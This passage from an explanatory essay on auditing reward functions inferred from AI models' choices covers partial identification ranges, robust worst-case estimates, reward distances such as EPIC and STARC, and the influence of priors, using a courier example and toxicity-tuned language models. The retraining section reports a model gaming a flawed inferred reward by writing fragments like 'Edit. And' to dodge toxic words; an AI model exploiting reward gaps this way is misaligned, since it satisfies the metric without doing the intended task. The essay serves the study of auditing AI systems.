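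Under the same assumption about the prior, a log-determinant of −897 means that a typical weight keeps about 65% of its prior variance. In the 8B model, a typical weight keeps more, about 73%, because the log-determinant of −1,285 is a total over 4,096 weights. The researchers nevertheless say this lower total shows that rewards become easier to identify as models grow.

Patel and colleagues prove that requiring a larger margin on failures leaves fewer feasible rewards, and conclude that this reduces ambiguity. In the max-margin version, a set of weights is feasible if θ·Δ ≥ M for every pair, where M is the margin. Suppose M is 0.8 and the method requires 1.6 on failures. Any weights that met the old requirement will meet the new one if they are doubled, and doubling them doesn't change how they rank responses. The stricter margin therefore rules out small weights, but it doesn't rule out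 any ranking of responses or any ratio between weights.

Their proof for the max-entropy version shows that fewer rewards stay below a fixed loss when failures count for more. Counting every pair twice would have the same effect without adding information. Emphasising failures can still change which reward fits best, because no reward fits all the pairs. Experiments have to test whether this change brings the reward closer to the true one, and the distances in their table give little evidence that it does when the method has to find failures unaided.

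### Spotting unfamiliar text

A posterior can be useful even if its width doesn't measure ambiguity. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and used the variance of the inferred reward to distinguish affected from unaffected responses. This achieved an AUC of 0.86–0.88, compared with 0.55–0.58, close to chance, for the toxicity classifier's score. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data.

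That correlation follows largely from the formula. If the weights are independent, the variance of a response's reward is the sum of its squared features, each multiplied by the variance of its weight. Because the features are centred on the training data, this sum is a weighted squared distance from the average training text. An auditor can therefore use the variance to spot responses unlike anything in the audit. But a simple distance measure might work just as well without inferring any reward, and the researchers didn't compare the two. The toxicity classifier is a weak baseline because it wasn't designed to detect irrelevant keywords.

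### What does retraining verify?

The best evidence against these doubts is that training on the later posteriors produced better models. Bou and colleagues used the average weights from each round as the reward to retrain the original baseline. With the round 1 reward, the 1B Llama model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds 2 to 5, it wrote fluent, relevant text, and its toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward.

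This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because retraining tests the reward on text that neither model had produced. The pairs contained few fragments like "Edit. And", so they provided little evidence about how to score such text, and training will lead a model to exploit gaps like this. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem. If the single round in the appendix is round 1, its reward identified the tuned response 76% of the time, slightly more often than the final reward did.

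Retraining verifies that the final reward is a usable training signal for this baseline on these kinds of prompts. It can't verify that the ambiguity is gone, because rewards that differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt have the same best policy, so they would all pass or all fail. More data alone would also be expected to produce the improvement after round 1. To show that the rounds themselves helped, the researchers would need to compare against a model trained on a reward fitted to all the pairs at once.

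The pairs don't determine the scale, but the scale affects the result of retraining. Suppose an auditor recovers the courier's gap of 0.8 and retrains the original robot. With a penalty of λ = 1, the inspection rate rises from 10% to 20%, as it did the first time. With λ = 0.5, it rises to 35%. An auditor who adjusts λ to match the original behaviour has fitted the scale to that behaviour, so the match isn't evidence for the scale.

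The other retraining results are similar, but some are weak tests. Joselowitz and colleagues found that the 70M model's share of toxic responses fell from 12.4% to 6.7% under the true reward and to 6.2% under the inferred one. For the 410M model, the true reward barely reduced toxicity (23.7% to 22.2%), so the inferred reward needed only a small effect to match it (22.3%). Patel and colleagues reached about 6% toxicity with their failure-aware reward, compared with 9% for a standard inferred reward and 4% for the true one. All these figures measure toxicity, so they don't show whether the models behave alike in other ways.

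Beigi and colleagues measured more than one kind of similarity. They retrained the baseline on the inferred reward and compared it with the tuned model and with models trained in other ways:

| Model | Divergence from the tuned model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.046 | 2.15 |
| Trained to imitate the tuned model's responses | 0.044 | 3.78 |
| Retrained on the inferred reward | 0.024 | 4.41 |
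| Trained by DPO on the same kind of pairs | 0.018 | 4.52 |
| Tuned model | 0 | 4.55 |

The retrained model closed 94% of the gap in true reward but only about half of the divergence. It scored nearly as well as the tuned model but still wrote differently, so the paper's description of the two as "functionally indistinguishable" holds for the score but not for the behaviour as a whole. DPO came closer on both measures without producing a separate reward model, so a close match in behaviour is weak evidence for an inferred reward here, as it was in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments.

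## How should an audit report what the data leave open?

If an audit publishes only one fitted set of weights, readers can't tell which weights could differ and still fit the data. The auditor can instead describe the feasible set, which is all the reward functions that fit the data and the stated assumptions, and give the range of answers to each question across that set.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

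Take the courier that never makes mistakes and trades time against money at a fixed rate. It has a weight of h on each hour saved and c on each euro saved, both positive. The auditor has seen two choices:

- The courier paid €4 to save two hours, so 2h ≥ 4c, and an hour is worth at least €2 to it.
- It refused to pay €4 to save half an hour, so 0.5h ≤ 4c, and an hour is worth at most €8.

The feasible set contains every pair of positive weights with a ratio h/c between 2 and 8. The auditor can now check claims against the whole set:

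| Claim | Range across the feasible set | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An hour is worth more than €1 | €2 to €8 | True |
| An hour is worth more than €5 | €2 to €8 | Open |
| The courier would pay €5 to save three hours | Net gain of €1 to €19 | True |
| The courier would pay €9 to save three hours | Net gain of −€3 to €15 | Open |

The auditor can narrow the range with one more choice by offering to save the courier an hour for €5. The range becomes €5 to €8 if the courier pays and €2 to €5 if it refuses.

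*Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities* (Manski, 2007) applies this reasoning to populations whose members have different preference weights. Suppose 70% of couriers would pay €2 to save an hour and 20% would pay €8. Anyone who would pay €8 would also pay €5, and anyone who would pay €5 would also pay €2, so the share who would pay €5 is between 20% and 70%. An auditor could apply the same reasoning to a language model whose preference weights vary with the prompt.

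With more features and several steps, the auditor needs a computer to find the ends of the range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show how to do this for predictions about new situations in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026). A program considers all payoffs that reproduce the observed choice probabilities and satisfy the stated assumptions, and searches for the largest answer they can give, then for the smallest. They prove that, for a question with a numerical answer, the possible answers form an interval, so the two ends describe it completely.

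In their example, a firm decides each period whether to be in a market, and a subsidy covers 20% of its entry cost. The subsidy actually reduces the share of time the firm spends in the market by 6.4 percentage points, because a firm that can return cheaply also leaves more readily. An analyst who sees only the firm's choices before the subsidy gets these ranges:

| Assumptions | Change in time spent in the market | Change in the firm's value |
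|---|---|---|
| Entry and fixed costs aren't negative, profits before these costs are known, and staying out earns nothing | −12.4 to 0 points | 0 to 1.82 |
| Also, profits rise with demand, and entering costs more than the first period's profit but less than the expected lifetime profit | −12.4 to −3.4 points | 0.45 to 1.82 |
| Also, the firm recovers the same amount on leaving whether demand is low or high | −12.4 to −4.2 points | 0.64 to 1.82 |

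The second set of assumptions is enough to settle the direction of both effects, and the third adds little. Under the second set, no payoffs that fit the choices satisfy the usual convention that a firm recovers nothing when it leaves.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues re-examined a 2007 study of export subsidies, which had found that subsidising export revenue gave the best return and subsidising entry costs the worst. That ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the study made, but only if the amount a firm recovers when it leaves the export market doesn't vary with its circumstances. Without that assumption, entry-cost subsidies could outperform revenue subsidies. An audit that ranks models or policies should likewise state the assumption its ranking depends on.

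These ranges assume that the analyst knows the choice probabilities exactly. A short record adds sampling error, which the audit should report separately. For example, if a request ended the job, the Boltzmann-rational courier with a 69% inspection rate would inspect between 27% and 69% of parcels, assuming that β = 1 and that its reward for an inspected delivery is between 0 and 2. If the 69% comes from only 1,000 jobs, sampling error widens the range to about 24–72%. More jobs would shrink only this extra margin.

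### How wrong could the answer be?

Some readers need a single number. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the answer whose largest possible error is smallest. They call that error the uninformativeness of the data for the question:

I = min over answers x of [ max over feasible rewards r of L(r, x) ]

L(r, x) is the loss from giving the answer x when r is the true reward. The inner part finds the largest possible loss for each answer, and the outer part picks the answer for which that loss is smallest.

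When the loss is the distance between x and the true number, the best answer is the middle of the range and the uninformativeness is half the width. If a courier values an hour at between €2 and €8, the best answer is €5, which is wrong by at most €3. An arbitrary value from the range, such as €2, could be wrong by €6. Offering the courier an hour for €5 would halve the range whichever option it chose, reducing the largest possible error to €1.50. At any other price, the courier's choice might leave more than half the range.

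The middle of the range depends on the units in which the auditor measures error. A range of €2 to €8 per hour is the same as 0.125 to 0.5 hours per euro, but the middle of the first is €5 per hour, while the middle of the second is 0.3125 hours per euro, or €3.20 per hour. The two ends describe the same range in either unit, so an audit should always give them, even if it also recommends a single number.

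Lazzati and Metelli tested their method on a simulated agent called Alice, who gets different rewards for passing a ball, a square and a triangle on a road. They estimated how much more Alice values always steering right than always steering left, a difference whose true value was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, including one demonstration and several comparisons, left a possible range of −0.62 to 1.02. The method's estimate was 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes negative numbers, the feedback doesn't establish which direction Alice prefers, and an audit that published only the 0.2 would wrongly suggest that it does.

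Measuring the loss also helps when the invariance criterion is too strict. Suppose one feasible reward gives two actions values of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0.9 and 1. The rewards disagree about which action is best, so the criterion rejects any claim about the best action. But someone who always takes the first action loses at most 0.1. (Lazzati and Metelli suggest that mixing the two actions equally would be better still, but this would lose 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes the first action 91% of the time and loses at most 0.09.)

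One drawback of the robust approach is computation. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm compares two policies efficiently by solving two convex optimisation problems, but they say that no single simple algorithm can handle every question. The approach also needs limits on the rewards, because otherwise the worst case could be infinitely bad. In their framework, every reward lies between 0 and 1.

A less obvious problem is that the safest reward to publish may not fit the data. Suppose the two feasible rewards for three actions are (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). The third action falls 0.5 short of the best action under either reward, which is the smallest worst-case loss available, but neither reward ranks it first. A reward that did would help someone who had to act, but would misdescribe the agent. An audit should therefore present a robust answer as a recommendation for a particular use.

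Finally, the calculation covers only errors that the assumptions allow. If the courier sometimes accepts a deal that is up to €1 worse than the alternative, the two observed choices imply only that an hour is worth between €1.50 and €10, and the largest error rises from €3 to €4.25. The €3 figure is smaller because it assumes that the courier never makes mistakes, which may be false. An auditor can report both figures and let readers judge which assumption is realistic.

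### Comparing two audits without comparing conventions

Two audits may describe the same values with very different numbers. Researchers therefore convert the rewards to a standard form before measuring the distance between them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC, which is unaffected by potential shaping and positive rescaling. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) developed a family of distances that are also unaffected by successor redistribution.

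1. **Remove shaping and redistribution.** Choose a reference policy, such as picking actions at random, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s. Replace the reward of each action with E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s). This is the action's advantage over the reference policy.
2. **Remove the scale.** Divide all the resulting numbers by their overall size, such as the square root of the sum of their squares.
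3. **Measure the distance** between the two standardised lists of numbers.

Suppose three audits of the courier report these rewards, with γ = 0.9:

| | Deliver unchecked | Request inspection | Leave at depot | Deliver inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Audit B | 2 | 5.4 | 1.2 | −2 |
| Audit C | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The STARC distance between A and B is 0, although their straight-line distance is 6.8. Under A, the three options at the start are worth 1 for an unchecked delivery, 1.8 for the inspected route and 0.6 for the depot. Their average is 1.13, so step 1 gives −0.13, 0.67 and −0.53, with 0 for delivering an inspected parcel. Under B, step 1 gives exactly twice these numbers, and step 2 removes the factor of two. C differs from A only in two small numbers, and the straight-line distance between them is 0.57. Their STARC distance is 0.65, on a scale where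 opposite rewards are 2 apart, because the depot is worth more than an unchecked delivery under C but less under A.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on how much someone could lose by using one reward to choose between policies when the other is correct. The loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. In tests on small random environments, the correlation between distance and loss was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC.

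These guarantees apply to one environment, because the first step uses its transition probabilities. An auditor who wants to know whether two rewards would lead to similar behaviour in another environment has to recalculate the distance with that environment's transition probabilities. EPIC doesn't use transition probabilities, which is an advantage if the future environment is unknown. It treats two rewards as different even if they differ only by successor redistribution, which is right when the transitions may change.

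EPIC depends instead on a coverage distribution, which the auditor chooses to set how much each possible step counts. Gleave and colleagues recommend one that covers all realistic steps. They prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss even in unseen environments, if the distribution covers the steps an optimal agent would take there. The limit can be too loose to use. With 32 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, a uniform distribution and rewards of 1 or −1, it can be as high as 13,000 at a distance of 0.01, although no policy could lose more than 40. EPIC's standard form also uses steps that may be impossible in practice. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate for such steps because its training data contained nothing similar.

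A distance between two rewards is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the version used in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all pairs of rewards are close to 0.5 apart, whereas two unrelated rewards in the courier example would typically be about 1.4 apart. A distance of 0.7 would be a poor match on the first scale and a fairly good one on the second. Sampling error can also distort the estimates. When Skalse and colleagues estimated distances in a simulated robot arm, a reward and a shaped copy of it came out 0.9 apart, although the true distance was 0. A random reward came out at 1.4, so the estimates were in the right order but their sizes were wrong. An auditor can provide a baseline by reporting the estimated distance from the reward to a shaped copy of itself and to a random reward.

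Even an exact distance between two rewards compares only one reward from each feasible set. From the same two choices, one auditor could report that the courier values an hour at €2 and another that it values an hour at €8, and the distance between their rewards would be positive although the courier hadn't changed. To show that an update changed a model's values, an auditor needs ranges that don't overlap. If the courier valued an hour at between €2 and €8 before an update and between €9 and €12 afterwards, it now values time more. If the second range were €5 to €10, the two versions might have identical values.

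Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing many learned rewards and trusting the largest cluster, because several methods arrived at similar rewards. This is reasonable if the methods make different assumptions, but methods that share a convention or a behavioural model may agree for that reason alone.

### What the prior contributes

A Bayesian auditor can report probabilities instead of a range, but Bayesian updating never changes the relative probabilities of rewards that fit the data equally well, as *Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (2024) shows for a general class of models. The relative probabilities the auditor reports within the feasible set therefore come entirely from the prior.

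For the courier that values an hour at between €2 and €8, here is what three priors imply:

| The prior is flat over | Average value of an hour | Probability that an hour is worth more than €5 |
|---|---|---|
| Euros per hour | €5.00 | 50% |
| The logarithm of euros per hour | €4.33 | 34% |
| Hours per euro | €3.70 | 20% |

All three priors sound neutral. Independent flat priors between 0 and 1 on the two weights, which many people would choose by default, also produce the last row. None of the differences between the rows comes from the courier's choices. But the claim that an hour is worth more than €1 has a probability of 100% in every row, because it holds across the whole feasible set.

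A posterior can therefore look more precise than the data justify, as in Bou and colleagues' audit. With the first prior, the central 95% interval for the courier runs from €2.15 to €7.85. If an hour is really worth €2.10, this interval will exclude the true value in every audit based on those two choices. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) cites a general proof that such intervals are too small by the usual standard, under which a 95% interval must contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

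*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes a compromise that the economists Giacomini and Kitagawa proposed in 2021. They keep one prior for what the data can determine and combine it with every possible prior for the rest. For the courier, the average value of an hour then ranges from €2 to €8, and the probability that an hour is worth more than €5 ranges from 0% to 100%. The €2 to €8 range is the feasible set again, but the method can also account for sampling error. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) takes a similar approach and calculates a posterior for the feasible set itself.

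An auditor can find out how much the prior matters by running the analysis under one prior and again under all priors, then comparing the resulting intervals. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) does this for a model of the oil market. The intervals for the effects of a disruption to oil supply were similar, so the choice of prior hardly mattered for those effects. The paper notes that in some other applications, much of the apparent information had come from the prior.

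### Worst case or average?

People who prefer worst-case reporting argue that no evidence could ever correct the part of the prior that the data don't inform. According to *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026), the most attractive feature of using all the priors is that the conclusions no longer depend on that part. This matters especially in audits, because a developer and a critic may want different conclusions and could each find a respectable prior that supports theirs.

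Bayesians reply that a worst-case report discards knowledge. An auditor may have good reason to think that €3 an hour is much more likely than €8, for example because similar couriers behaved that way, but a range doesn't show this difference. Ranges also depend on judgement, since the auditor chose the limits of 0 and 2 on the reward for an inspected delivery. A prior would at least allow the probability to decline gradually instead of cutting off at those limits.

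A decision based on the worst case can also change when the same loss is added to every option. Suppose an operator must choose fast or cheap delivery for someone whose time is worth either €8 or €2 an hour. At €8, fast delivery loses nothing and cheap delivery loses 3. At €2, fast delivery loses 2 and cheap delivery loses nothing. The worst loss is 2 for fast delivery and 3 for cheap delivery, so the operator chooses fast. Now suppose that at €2 an hour both options lose a further 10 for some unrelated reason. The worst losses become 12 and 10, and the operator switches to cheap delivery, although the difference between the options is the same as before at both values of time. A Bayesian wouldn't switch. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* acknowledges that its own robust rules share this sensitivity when they use the loss. Using regret, the loss compared with the best available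 option, avoids the problem because the extra 10 cancels.

It seems best for a published audit to start with the range of weights the data allow, because readers who disagree about priors can all accept it. The auditor can then add results under several named priors, including at least one a sceptic would choose. If the range is wide, someone who has to make a decision needs more than that, and can use the prior they find most convincing.

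### What a reader needs to check a claim

A reader can check a claim about weights only if the audit gives enough detail to reconstruct the feasible set. Here is what an audit of the courier might include for the claim that an hour is worth more than €1:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data source | The courier's own choices: it paid €4 to save two hours and refused to pay €4 to save half an hour. There were no other offers. |
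| Planner assumption | The courier never picks the worse option, knows how much time each offer saves, and cares only about time and money, at a fixed rate. |
| Normalisation | The weight on a euro is 1. |
| Feature units | Hours saved and euros saved. |
| Range across the feasible set | An hour is worth €2 to €8. If the courier makes mistakes of up to €1, the range is €1.50 to €10. |

For a language model, the description of the data source should include the prompts, the order of the options, the sampling temperature and any choices the auditor left out. The description of the planner assumption should include β and the discount where they matter, and any effects the auditor treated as biases.

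Changing the normalisation shouldn't affect a claim that the data settle, and a reader can test this. If the weight on a euro were set to 2 instead of 1, the weight on an hour would double, and an hour would still be worth €2 to €8. When a prediction depends on values that the auditor has fixed by assumption, the choice of which values to fix matters. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) looks for the choice that makes a given prediction least sensitive to small errors in those values.

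The audit should also publish the weights at each end of the range. Here, if a euro has a weight of 1, an hour has a weight of 2 at one end and 8 at the other. A reader can confirm in a minute that both fit the two choices, so the range is at least that wide. To confirm that it is no wider, the reader needs the constraints. Any value below €2 an hour contradicts the first choice, and any value above €8 contradicts the second.
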